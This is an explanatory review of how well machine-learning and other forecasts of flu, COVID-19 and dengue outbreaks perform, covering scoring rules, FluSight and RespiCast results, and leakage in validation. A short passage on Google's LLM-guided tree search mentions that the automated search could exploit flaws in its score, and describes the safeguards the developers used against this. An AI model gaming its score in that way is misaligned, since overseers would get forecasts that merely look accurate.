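# How reliable are machine-learning forecasts of infectious-disease outbreaks? Resolution, population size, data and validation

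## What an outbreak forecast is and how it is scored

An infectious-disease forecast estimates how many people in a given place will fall ill, enter hospital or die over the coming days, weeks or months. An outbreak alarm is a related tool that warns when cases exceed, or will soon exceed, the number expected for that place and period. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting challenge called FluSight almost every winter since 2013. CDC's *About Flu Forecasting* lists uses for the forecasts, including allocating antiviral drugs, placing staff and hospital beds, and advising the public when to reduce contact. Epidemiologists have long made such forecasts with equations and statistics. Many now also use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data and applies them to new data.

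### What goes in and what comes out

Most forecasts start from past case counts, with one number per day or week for each area. Modellers can add many other kinds of data. *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) lists mobility data (records of how people travel), internet searches, wastewater samples, pharmacy sales and satellite images of car parks near hospitals. Weather matters for dengue, because mosquitoes carry the virus. Population figures turn counts into rates, so that officials can compare a large state with a small one. In one set of COVID-19 models described in slides from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), almost all used case data, ten used demographic data and nine used mobility data.

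A forecast's target is the quantity it predicts, and its horizon is how far ahead it looks. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the main target was the number of people admitted to hospital with influenza each week, nationally and in each state, and the horizon ran from the current week to three weeks ahead. A forecast's resolution, meaning the size of its areas and time steps, varies a good deal. The European hub RespiCast collects forecasts for 26 whole countries, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026). The Flu MetroCast Hub, which appears in MADMC's *comparative guide to influenza modeling tools* (2026), forecasts the share of emergency visits due to flu, down to the level of metropolitan areas.

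Reports arrive late and agencies revise them, so even the current week's figures have to be estimated. An estimate that corrects for missing reports is called a nowcast. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a system that, for this reason, runs a nowcasting step before it forecasts.

Some targets describe a whole season, such as the week or height of its peak. The choice of target affects which model is best. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (Tabataba et al., 2017) compared six forecasting methods on US influenza and found that none was best on every target. Even for a single target, the ranking depended on the error measure.

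Forecasts of any target usually take one of two forms. The first is a number with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) forecast 4,100 to 24,000 US admissions for the week ending February 28, a range whose top is nearly six times its bottom.

The other form is a yes-or-no alarm, which requires deciding what counts as an outbreak. The random-forest system in *AI-based prediction of dengue incidence using climatic, environmental, and socio-demographic factors* warns one month ahead when it predicts that a district's cases will exceed the 75th percentile of that district's own history, a level that about a quarter of past months exceeded. The weather-based index for the Chinese province of Hainan in *Meteorological drivers and short-term prediction of dengue fever* uses a much lower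 threshold, a single locally acquired case anywhere in the province. Some alarms do not predict outbreaks. The Early Aberration Reporting System, a CDC tool, only detects recent anomalies, as *Forecasting and Early Warning Systems for Dengue Outbreaks* notes.

### The families of models

Mechanistic models describe how infection spreads. The simplest divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R). Each day β × S × I / N people catch the disease and γ × I people recover, where β is the rate of transmission and γ the rate of recovery. In a town of 10,000 with 100 infectious people, 9,900 susceptible people, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, about 30 people catch the disease in a day and 10 recover, so the number of infectious people rises to about 120. That number keeps rising until the susceptible share of the town drops below γ / β, which here is one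 third, and then it falls. The model can therefore forecast a peak before the data show any slowing, but the forecast will be wrong if people change their behaviour and β shifts.

Statistical time-series models predict next week's count from the counts in recent weeks, and often from the same weeks of earlier years, without modelling how the disease spreads. The weights on these earlier counts are estimated from past data. ARIMA, a standard method of this type, combines past values with past forecast errors.

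Machine-learning models can represent much more complicated relations between inputs and outcome. A decision tree splits the data by a series of tests, such as whether last month's rainfall exceeded some level, and a random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of such trees. Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of adjustable weights. Recurrent networks process a series in order, which suits case counts over time. Graph networks treat regions as points joined by links, so that a rise in one region can affect the forecast for another. *Machine Learning for Infectious Disease Risk Prediction* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2025) describes a graph network whose links come from Google's daily mobility data. The newest type is the pretrained time-series model, which developers train on large collections of series, many unrelated to disease, and then apply to case counts. *Understanding Key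 Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) compares 17 deep-learning models, some pretrained, on forecasting influenza one to four weeks ahead.

An ensemble combines several models. The FluSight ensemble takes the median of its member teams' forecasts. Other hybrids combine a mechanistic model and a neural network in a single system, so the families of models overlap. CDC classified the 2023–24 models by words in their descriptions, and it labelled a model as artificial intelligence or machine learning if the description included "Bayesian". A model could also have several labels, so comparisons between families deserve some caution. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found no type of model that consistently outperformed the others, though ensembles did better overall.

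### Scoring a number and its interval

Suppose a model forecasts next week's flu admissions in one state. Its median forecast is 100, its 50% prediction interval is 90 to 110, and its 80% interval is 80 to 120. The actual number of admissions turns out to be 130.

The absolute error is the distance between the median and the outcome, here 30. It ignores the intervals, so a forecaster who admitted to great uncertainty and one who was nearly certain would score the same. The interval score corrects this. For an interval from l to u that should miss with probability α:

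Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. The 80% interval has α = 0.2 and a width of 40, and the outcome lies 10 above its upper end, so the score is 40 + 10 × 10 = 140. Had 110 people been admitted, the score would have been the width alone, 40. A narrower 80% interval of 95 to 105 would have scored 10 + 10 × 5 = 60 on that outcome, which is worse because the outcome falls outside it. The penalty also grows with the interval's confidence level. Each admission outside the range adds 10 points at 80% and 40 points at 95%.

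The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for a median m, an outcome y and K intervals as:

WIS = (½ × |y − m| + the sum over all intervals of (α/2) × interval score) / (K + ½)

In the example, the median contributes ½ × 30 = 15. The 50% interval scores 20 + 4 × 20 = 100 and has a weight of 0.25, so it contributes 25. The 80% interval contributes 0.1 × 140 = 14. The total is 54, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 21.6 admissions. With no intervals, the formula reduces to the absolute error. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered US forecasts during the pandemic, used eleven intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026) describes WIS as the field's de facto standard.

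WIS is a proper score, so forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting anything other than what they believe. The score that FluSight used until the 2018–19 season lacked this property. WIS also penalises large misses fairly lightly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, with means of 60 and 80, for an outcome of 190. The first does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, because it was more spread out. The second does better on WIS, where lower is better, scoring 87.8 against 103.9 because it was closer. The closer forecast is arguably better for a hospital planner, but even its 95th percentile was only 128 beds. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate where a single bad miss would have serious consequences.

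A WIS of 21.6 is hard to interpret alone, so forecasters usually compare it with the score of the last-value baseline, which repeats the most recent observation. The baseline's intervals can come from the size of past week-to-week changes. If the state had 90 admissions last week, and the count moved by at most 15 in half of past weeks and by at most 30 in 80% of them, the baseline has a median of 90, a 50% interval of 75 to 105 and an 80% interval of 60 to 120. Its WIS for the outcome of 130 is 27.4. The model's relative WIS is its own score divided by the baseline's, 21.6 / 27.4 = 0.79, and a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. Even this simple baseline did better than nine of the models that teams contributed to FluSight in the 2023–24 season.

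Relative scores from different studies are not interchangeable because studies calculate them differently. CDC takes logarithms of the counts before scoring, which keeps populous states from dominating the average. Forecasting 100 admissions when 200 occur then counts as the same error as forecasting 10 when 20 occur, although it is ten times as large on the ordinary scale. *EpiFlow* ranks models by comparing every pair of them and uses ARIMA as the baseline instead of the last observed value.

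Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals. If a model's 95% intervals contain 17 of 20 outcomes, coverage is 85% and the intervals are too narrow. Coverage has to be read alongside WIS, because intervals too wide to be useful can still reach 100% coverage. A season's average can also hide a week of low coverage. FluSight's coverage in 2023–24 was lowest on December 30, when hospital admissions peaked.

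### Scoring an alarm

An alarm is either right or wrong in a given week, so its scores come from counting. Imagine 200 weeks of surveillance, 20 of them with an outbreak:

| | Outbreak | No outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 (true positives, TP) | 18 (false positives, FP) |
| No alarm | 5 (false negatives, FN) | 162 (true negatives, TN) |

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) = 15/20 = 75%, the share of outbreaks that set off an alarm.
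- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 162/180 = 90%, the share of outbreak-free periods without an alarm.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP) = 15/33 = 45%, the share of alarms that were real.

More than half of these alarms were false, which neither sensitivity nor specificity shows by itself.

A lower threshold for raising an alarm generally increases sensitivity and reduces specificity. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, ran 21 detection algorithms on simulated weekly counts. The most sensitive algorithm raised an alarm in 79.5% of outbreak weeks and had a specificity of 52.0%. The most specific algorithm had a specificity of 99.4% and a sensitivity of 20.7%.

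The result also depends on whether weeks or outbreaks are counted. In the same study, the improved Farrington method gave an alarm in 20.5% of outbreak weeks but detected 43.3% of outbreaks at least once. Both figures can be called "sensitivity". Specificity can be even harder to determine, because it requires a clear definition of a period without an outbreak. *Alarm Variables for Dengue Outbreaks* did not report it because such periods were too difficult to define.

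A forecast can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Suppose officials in the flu example had defined an outbreak as more than 125 admissions and raised an alarm whenever the median forecast exceeded 125. The median was 100, so they would have raised no alarm before the outbreak of 130 admissions, even though the model beat its baseline by 21%.

### Where researchers disagree

One view is that the forecasts are good enough to use. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) found that 12 of 39 models, including its own ensemble, consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. A more sceptical view is that much published accuracy comes from weak tests. *SpatialEpiBench* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) tested models that use spatial information, starting the forecasts from a succession of dates, and most did worse than the last-value baseline. A third view is that epidemics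 themselves set the limit, because chance and human behaviour alter their course in ways that records of past cases cannot show. The disagreement is about whether finer resolution helps or merely adds noise, how large a population must be before its case counts become predictable, and how much late or faulty data distort a model's forecasts. It also matters for the common claim that validating outbreak alarms by sensitivity and specificity guards against failure.

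## The case that the forecasts are good enough to use

The best evidence for this view comes from forecasts that teams submit before anyone knows the outcome. FluSight teams send CDC their forecasts every week during the flu season, and CDC scores them once hospitals have reported. The teams have to use the data available that week, even when some reports are late, and they can't adjust their models to fit the outcome.

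Retrospective studies lack this protection. *Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Charles, 2025) describes a system that ran nine models on 757 combinations of disease and region, for diseases such as brucellosis and Q fever. For each combination, the system selected the model with the lowest error on the test data. A health department forecasting next month's cases cannot choose a model this way, because next month's data do not exist yet.

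### FluSight in 2025–26

From November 22, 2025 to May 20, 2026, CDC collected forecasts of weekly flu hospital admissions for all 50 states, Washington, D.C., and the country. Thirty-four teams contributed 53 models, and CDC evaluated 39 of them. Of the 14 it did not evaluate, ten had submitted fewer than 75% of the required forecasts. Without such a minimum, a model could get a misleadingly good score by skipping the difficult weeks.

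Twelve of the 39 models beat the last-value baseline in every jurisdiction. This is a strict test, since a model could beat the baseline nationally and in 49 states and still fail because of one small state. The other 27 models did not necessarily lose to the baseline overall.

CDC's own ensemble, one of the twelve, came 7th. Officials could not have known in December which six models would do better, because CDC published the ranking the following September. Past results are not a safe guide either. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports the record of Influpaint, which adapts a technique from image generators to fill in the part of a flu season that has not happened yet. In 2023–24 it had a relative WIS of 1.10, worse than the baseline, and came 20th of 27 models, so anyone using those scores to choose a model in autumn 2024 would have rejected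 it. But its developers had improved the training data and the algorithm, and the next season its relative WIS was 0.71, which put it 11th of 36. It came first that season on ordinary WIS, which gives more weight to places with many admissions.

The ensemble's worst failure in 2025–26 came at the height of the season. Admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked nationally at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27. Neither its 50% nor its 95% intervals captured the increase in late December or the fall in mid-January.

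A defender of the forecasts can reply that the baseline also does badly in such weeks, because it is always too low while admissions are rising and too high while they are falling. This is a fair point about relative scores, and it explains how an ensemble can beat the baseline over a season in which it missed the main rise. But a better relative score is less help to a hospital, which has to find beds for all the patients who arrive.

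The same weakness had appeared a year earlier. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the 2024–25 season by comparing the weeks before, around and after each state's peak. Errors were about twice as large around the peak as in either other period. Most teams' 95% intervals were also too narrow.

### Google's winning model

Google's model came first in 2025–26, as Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*. CDC (2026) listed the entry during the season as Google_SAI-FluEns. It appears to be the system that Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, since Shamsi is also an author of that paper and the system entered the same season with an ensemble.

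The system uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write programs that forecast flu. It runs each program, scores its forecasts and has the language model revise the promising ones, producing a branching tree of versions. An ensemble then combines the forecasts of several finished programs. These programs can be statistical, mechanistic or machine-learning models, so the entry's "AI" label describes how Google produced them more than how they work.

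A search of this kind can exploit flaws in the score. Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a log scale prevented this. They also used an automated judge to check that each program implemented the scientific theory it was supposed to.

Google first tested the approach on old COVID-19 data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes how the system rebuilt eight models that teams had submitted to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Six of the rebuilt models did better than the originals. The two that did worse lacked outside data that the originals had used. The language model may have picked up from its training text which methods had worked during the pandemic. The 2025–26 test avoids this problem because the season had not yet happened. It covered influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and Martinson and colleagues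 found that their ensemble consistently matched or outperformed the ensembles from CDC's hubs. Their ensemble handled RSV despite having little past data to learn from.

The practical gain may mostly be saved labour. Expert teams build and adjust most forecasting models by hand, and there are too few teams to cover every county or every new disease. A system that writes competent models by itself could cover some of the counties and diseases that these teams can't.

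Finishing first in a single season is weak evidence that a model will win again, and the winner can depend on who does the calculation. Influpaint's developers found that their model had the best average WIS in 2024–25, whereas Delphi found that PSI-PROF did. A rank also doesn't show the margin. In Delphi's comparison, PSI-PROF scored 128.6 and the FluSight ensemble 140.8, a difference of about 9%. Delphi added that the standard deviation of scores across forecasts was often larger than their average, so small differences between averages deserve little weight.

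### Ten seasons of FluSight

A longer record gives a better idea of which results last. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* covers the six seasons from 2014–15 to 2019–20 and the four from 2021–22 to 2024–25. Teams forecast influenza-like illness (doctor visits for flu-like symptoms, whether or not a test had confirmed flu) in the first six seasons and hospital admissions in the last four.

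Statistical models generally forecast influenza-like illness better than mechanistic and machine-learning models did. In the later seasons, when the target was hospital data instead, there was no consistent difference. The scoring method also changed, and either change could have removed the earlier gap, so the results don't establish that machine learning caught up. The ten seasons do show that a model's type is not a good reason to trust or reject its forecasts.

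Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice may explain this, or teams with poor results may have dropped out, leaving the better ones with the longest records.

CDC's ensemble was among the top models every year, while individual models performed much less consistently. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The ensemble ranked 2nd in the first season and 5th in the second. Health departments therefore have a much stronger case for using the ensemble than for using a randomly chosen machine-learning model.

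### Why combining models helps

Averaging forecasts helps when models err in different directions. Suppose that 100 people will be admitted to hospital next week, and one model forecasts 120 while another forecasts 90. Their average, 105, is closer than either forecast. If the second model had forecast 110 instead, the average would have been 115, and its error of 15 would have equalled the average of the two models' errors.

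The same idea can be put in a formula. Take N models that are right on average, each with a typical error of σ. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two models, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. The typical error of the average forecast is then:

σ × √((1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N)

With 28 models and unrelated errors, this comes to 0.19σ, a reduction of about four fifths. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.78σ. Five models with that correlation give 0.82σ, and no number of models could bring it below 0.77σ, so adding more models helps very little once they make similar mistakes.

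A correlation of 0.6 between models' errors is realistic. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of COVID-19 Forecast Hub models. When they sorted the models into four groups of similar ones, the correlation within groups was 0.91. They attribute this to modellers using the same surveillance data and a small set of methods, and to their tuning each model for its own accuracy, which makes models resemble one another.

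They also report that, from April 2020 to November 2021, the median error among the hub's 28 models was 87% of the baseline's, the best model's was 67%, and the ensemble's was 66%. With a correlation of 0.6 and a typical model at 87%, the formula gives 68% for the ensemble. The match is partly luck, since real models have biases and differ in skill, but it suggests that correlated errors are much of the reason the ensemble's gain was limited.

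Dudley and Eisenberg's illustration overstates how much the hub could have gained from more varied models. They calculate that 28 models with unrelated errors, each only 5% better than the baseline, would produce an ensemble 97% better than the baseline. They divide the error by 28, but averaging divides the variance, a squared quantity, by 28, so it divides the error by only the square root of 28, or about 5.3. The correct improvement is about 82%. This is still far above the 34% the hub achieved, so it supports their argument for more varied models.

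An ensemble that beats the best single model by 1% looks rather good to a health official, though some regard it as a disappointment. In April 2020 nobody knew which of the 28 models would turn out best, and the ensemble was about as accurate as that model without anyone having to guess which it was.

FluSight combines forecasts using the median rather than the mean, which gives some protection against a single wild forecast. If five models forecast 90, 100, 105, 110 and 400 admissions, the mean is 161 and the median is 105.

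Combining forecasts cannot remove a mistake that all the models make. According to Delphi, its own models and the better models from other teams predicted the decline in flu far too early in 2024–25. The median of those forecasts would also have been too early. This helps explain why an ensemble whose models all depend on the same recent counts can do well over a whole season and still miss a sudden change.

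### The European evidence

RespiCast, which ECDC launched in 2023, makes it less likely that FluSight's success was due to American data or to the skill of a few American teams. RespiCast teams forecast the rates of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection one to four weeks ahead. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* covers the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. For both illnesses, the ensemble beat the last-value baseline and the individual models in most countries and most forecasting rounds, on absolute error as well as WIS.

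The prediction intervals were reliable on the whole but tended to be too narrow, particularly in some countries. If a clinic staffs for the upper end of a 95% interval, and misses are equally common on each side, demand should exceed that level about one week in 40. If the interval contains only 85% of outcomes, the clinic will be short of staff about one week in 13, three times as often as it planned for.

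The RespiCast ensemble also lost some of its advantage in certain weeks. According to the evaluation, likely causes include noisier data, reporting delays and fewer teams taking part. An ensemble relies on several teams to keep submitting forecasts, so it can get worse when teams stop, even if neither the disease nor the models have changed.

Schienle describes results for Germany in 2024–25 from a system with eight models for visits to general practitioners and for hospital admissions with severe respiratory infections. Most of the models beat simple benchmarks, and the forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside the forecast intervals about as often as they should. The ensemble was among the best performers, but unlike ensembles in earlier projects of the same kind, it did not consistently beat the individual models.

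### Dengue forecasts "with 80% accuracy"

Evidence from outside North America and Europe is harder to find, and some of it reaches the public in a misleading form. Northeastern University's *Researchers use machine learning to predict dengue fever with 80% accuracy* reports that the university's researchers can predict the emergence of an outbreak with that accuracy. The article does not define the figure, which most readers would take to mean that the model is right about four outbreaks in five.

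The underlying study, *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts* (Wu, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), forecast the number of dengue cases in a province one to three months ahead, not whether an outbreak would occur. It combined mechanistic, statistical and machine-learning models in several ways. One method weighted every model equally, another gave more weight to models that had recently done well, and a third used only the most accurate model of recent months. Unlike Charles's system, these methods chose models only by their past errors, so a health ministry could use them in practice.

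Their retrospective test covered more than 180 places in Brazil, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Thailand, Peru and Puerto Rico. No single model was best everywhere, but the ensembles consistently ranked in the top three. They remained in the top three in a real-time test in 2022–23, when the researchers had to work with late and incomplete reports.

Even the best ensemble made large errors. One month ahead, its average error was 38.5% of a place's average monthly cases, rising to 54.5% at two months and 62.7% at three. The next-best models, which predict each province's cases from recent counts there and in other provinces, had errors of about 40%, 55% and 64%, so the ensembles were only slightly more accurate. Subtracting the one-month error from 100% gives 61.5%, so the 80% figure must have been calculated another way.

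Even a properly defined accuracy of 80% would be a poor measure of how well a system predicts outbreaks. In the earlier example of 200 weeks with 20 outbreak weeks, a system that never raised an alarm would be right in 180 weeks, an accuracy of 90%. The study is good evidence that ensembles can make dengue forecasts more dependable across many provinces, but it does not support treating the 80% as the chance that a warning is correct.

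### How far the good results extend

Nearly all of this success is at short range. CDC publishes state flu forecasts for the current week and the next two, and RespiCast stops at four weeks. Longer forecasts have a weaker record. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the overall peak fell within the range expected before the season, but that individual diseases did not behave as CDC's experts had expected. In *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics*, sixteen teams forecast total cases, peak size and peak timing for eight dengue seasons in Iquitos and San Juan. Ensembles again beat individual models. But forecasts made early in the season had little skill, and skill was generally lowest in the seasons with the most cases, when good forecasts would have been most useful.

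Short forecasts can still be useful. Two weeks is enough time to change a staff rota or postpone routine operations, though not to build a ward or produce a vaccine. In October 2026 CDC opened a website with local flu forecasts, which it said could help officials plan for demand and direct resources. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), CDC says the tool identifies peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches at state level, and up to a week and a half earlier at community level. These figures measure the gain over older methods, not how much notice officials get before a peak. Neither CDC's description of possible uses nor accuracy scores can show that the forecasts improve decisions. That would require comparing what hospitals did with the forecasts and without them.

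Most places in these evaluations have established reporting systems. Even within Europe, RespiCast's errors were consistently higher in some countries than in others. The dengue study extends the evidence to middle-income countries, but only to those whose health authorities publish regular counts for each province.

Most of the diseases are also familiar. Flu returns each winter, so a model can learn the normal rise and fall from previous seasons. COVID-19 is the main exception, and it supports the case for using the forecasts, because the hub's ensemble had an error 34% below the baseline's while the disease was still new. But that record begins in April 2020, when the virus had already reached every US state and models had weeks of counts to learn from. It does not cover the period when officials were deciding how to respond to the first cases.

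## The case that published accuracy comes from weak tests

FluSight teams submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, but many published models have never been tested this way. Their developers train them on one part of a historical record and measure the error on another. The reported accuracy therefore depends on how the developers divided the record and what they compared the model with, and sceptics argue that these choices often make a model look much better than it would be in use. When *The EpiBench Platform to Propel AI/ML-based Epidemic Forecasting* (2021) appeared, a Google Scholar search for "covid forecasting" returned 14,000 results. The paper said that the epidemic papers then arriving at AI conferences all lacked a well-defined benchmark, meaning a shared set of data and rules for comparing models.

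### Random splitting

Suppose a region has these weekly case counts over one wave: 10, 14, 20, 30, 44, 62, 80, 92, 96, 88, 72, 54. A developer picks weeks 4, 7 and 10 at random as test data and trains a model on the other nine. The model forecasts each week as the average of the two training weeks closest to it in time. A random forest with the date as an input can behave in much the same way, because its trees group nearby dates together.

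For week 4, the model averages the closest training weeks, weeks 3 and 5, which had 20 and 44 cases, and forecasts 32. The actual count is 30. But a health department in week 3 does not yet have the count for week 5. With only earlier weeks, the same model averages weeks 2 and 3 and forecasts 17.

| Week | Actual cases | Forecast after a random split | Forecast from earlier weeks only | Last-value baseline |
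|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 32 | 17 | 20 |
| 7 | 80 | 77 | 53 | 62 |
| 10 | 88 | 84 | 94 | 96 |
| Average error | | 3 | 15.3 | 12 |

The random split makes the model look four times as accurate as the baseline. In real use it would be worse than the baseline.

Statisticians call this leakage, meaning that the model's development used information a forecaster would not have had. Leakage can also affect models that never receive the date. Developers usually cut a series into overlapping windows, such as 12 weeks of inputs followed by the week to forecast. Two windows that start a week apart share 11 of their 12 input weeks, and the outcome of the earlier window is an input of the later one. If the developer shuffles the windows before dividing them into training and test sets, most test windows will have near-copies in the training data. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025)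 measured the effect on a type of recurrent network. The effect was largest in ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, and in some configurations it changed the measured error by more than 20%.

Smoothing makes neighbouring values even more alike. Some of the COVID-19 series that researchers use are seven-day averages, so the values for two consecutive days share six days of reports.

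*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random splitting with tests that preserve time order and found random splitting adequate for typical benchmark data with no time structure. The two kinds of test even agreed on foreign-exchange data, where past prices do little to predict future ones. Case counts are very different because this week's infections cause next week's.

Leakage can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) describes a study of ships' fuel use in which splitting the data randomly could change the ranking of models as well as overstate their accuracy. Leakage raises the test score of a flexible model that can memorise neighbouring weeks more than that of a simple model that cannot.

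### Other ways to get a good score

A developer can avoid this kind of leakage by training on earlier years and testing on later ones. *Geographic expansion, not viral intensification, leads to human dengue outbreaks in Mexico* did this with monthly data from Mexican states. The training data ended in 2021, a validation period covered 2022 and 2023, and the final test covered 2024 and 2025. Those last two years contain 768 monthly observations, but the states share much of the same weather and often the same epidemic, so the observations are closer to two independent tests than to 768. A poor model can score well if the test years are quiet. A single split can also understate how well a good model would perform in use. By the end of 2025, the Mexican models' newest training data were four years old, and a health ministry would probably have retrained the models by then.

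Choosing a model's settings by their error in the test period makes the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, all with a true average error of 100 cases. Because the test period is short, each measured error differs from 100 by about 10 through chance. If these differences are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 versions will have a measured error of about 81 on average. The developer could then publish a 19% improvement that is due entirely to chance. Charles's system has this flaw because it chose among nine models by their error on the test data.

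Choosing inputs can leak information from the test data in the same way. A developer might search a whole dengue record for the rainfall delay that best matches cases, and only then set aside the last few years for testing, even though those years have already influenced the choice of delay. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends repeating any such selection inside each training set. It also warns that information has probably leaked if a model still beats chance after the outcomes are randomly shuffled.

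A study can avoid all of these mistakes and still mislead by leaving out the last-value baseline. In the 12-week example, the baseline's forecasts have a correlation of 0.92 with the actual counts. On a chart, they would follow the epidemic curve closely, one week late. If a paper reported the same correlation for a neural network but left out the baseline, readers might be impressed without knowing that repeating the last count does as well.

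Averages over a year can hide large errors in the weeks that matter most. In a hypothetical year with 44 quiet weeks and 8 outbreak weeks, a model has an average error of 2 cases in the quiet weeks and 50 in the outbreak weeks, while the baseline has errors of 5 and 40. Over the year, the model's average error is 9.4 and the baseline's is 10.4, so the model looks 10% better even though its error during the outbreak was 25% larger. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives large misses more weight because it squares the errors before averaging them and then takes the square root. If the errors were the same size within each period, RMSE would be 19.7 for the model and 16.3 for the baseline. It is safest to report outbreak weeks separately.

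### How common weak tests are

*Advances in mosquito-borne disease surveillance using machine learning* (Geffroy, Bogado Machuca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 studies published from 2010 to 2024. Of these, 53% used cross-validation, and only another 16% used a form of it that accounts for time order. A further 7% tested on a single held-out set of data, and 23% did no validation or did not describe it clearly. None tested a model on data from an outside source.

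The 53% is not the share of dengue forecasts that suffer from leakage, because the review also covers risk maps and studies of mosquito habitats, which often aim to fill in places without data rather than to forecast. For such work, the usual advice is to hold out whole blocks of time or territory. *Interactions between climate change, urban infrastructure and mobility are driving dengue emergence* did this in Vietnam, on the grounds that disease incidence depends too strongly on location for fully random splits. The 23% is harder to excuse, because readers of those studies cannot tell whether the reported accuracy is meaningful.

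Keshavamurthy, Dixon and colleagues (2022), at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, conducted the broadest review, *Predicting infectious disease for biopreparedness and response*. They screened 16,148 articles and examined 237, published between January 2001 and May 2021. They did not count how the studies split their data or how many included a last-value baseline, so the review cannot show how common leakage was. But it does show that many of the tests used little data.

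Of the 237 articles, 132 (55.7%) used no more than one year of data. With only one year of data on a seasonal disease, a developer cannot train a model on one full season and test it on another. The records were short partly because 88 of the articles were about COVID-19, for which no longer record existed at the time. Even so, one or two waves were too few to test whether a model could forecast the next.

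Only 21 articles (8.9%) quantified the uncertainty of their predictions, so readers cannot calculate coverage or a meaningful WIS for the rest. Only 18 (7.6%) explained how they handled missing data. The most common error measure, used in 98 articles, was RMSE, which at least penalises large misses.

Keshavamurthy and colleagues also write that machine learning has outperformed traditional statistical techniques. Their evidence is largely published comparisons, so if those tests were weak, their review has the same weakness.

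### The rolling-origin test

A rolling-origin test imitates what a forecaster does in practice. *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control*, a study of the Mekong Delta in Vietnam, used this kind of test. The researchers fitted each model to data from 2004 to January 2012 and forecast February, March and April. They compared the forecasts with the actual counts, added February to the training data, refitted the model and forecast March, April and May. They repeated this each month to the end of 2016.

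The forecast's origin is the date of the last training observation, and it "rolls" forward through the record. Every forecast uses only earlier data, and the test covers an epidemic's quiet months, rises, peaks and declines.

A developer can look at the results of a rolling test, adjust the model and run the test again. The Mekong researchers dealt with this by setting aside the data from 2017 to 2022. They used the rolling results to compare models and combine the best ones, then evaluated the ensemble on the later years.

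The training period can also slide forward instead of growing. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) produced 133 weekly sets of forecasts between March 2022 and September 2024, each time fitting its models to only the latest ten weeks of data. A short window lets a model adapt when a new variant changes the pattern, but gives it almost no data from earlier waves.

### SpatialEpiBench

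Lyu, Turcan and Wilder built SpatialEpiBench to test whether information about neighbouring regions improves forecasts. Several graph networks for epidemics rely on such information, but their developers often tested them on a single chronological split of the data.

The benchmark has 11 main datasets, nine daily and two weekly. One covers influenza-like illness in the United States from 2010 to 2019. The others are mostly COVID-19 series of cases, test results, doctor visits and hospital admissions, and they include case data from Canada and Australia. Lyu and colleagues compared 11 spatial methods with three that use no information about neighbouring areas: ARIMA, a simple linear model called DLinear, and the last-value baseline. Eight of the spatial methods were general designs, mostly developed for tasks such as traffic forecasting, and three were specific to epidemics.

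Every method that needed training used the latest 100 observations, the first 80 for training and the other 20 for checking the fit. It then made forecasts from each of the next eight dates, using the 12 most recent observations as input each time, and was then retrained from scratch on a new set of 100. Forecast horizons were one to 28 days for daily data and one to four weeks for weekly data.

Across all regions, dates and horizons, every method beat the last-value baseline less than half the time, and many beat it much less often. Almost all had a substantially higher RMSE than the baseline. For influenza-like illness, every method did worse than the baseline at one week ahead, though some did slightly better at four weeks. This makes sense because a count can change only by a limited amount in a week, and the last value becomes outdated as the horizon lengthens.

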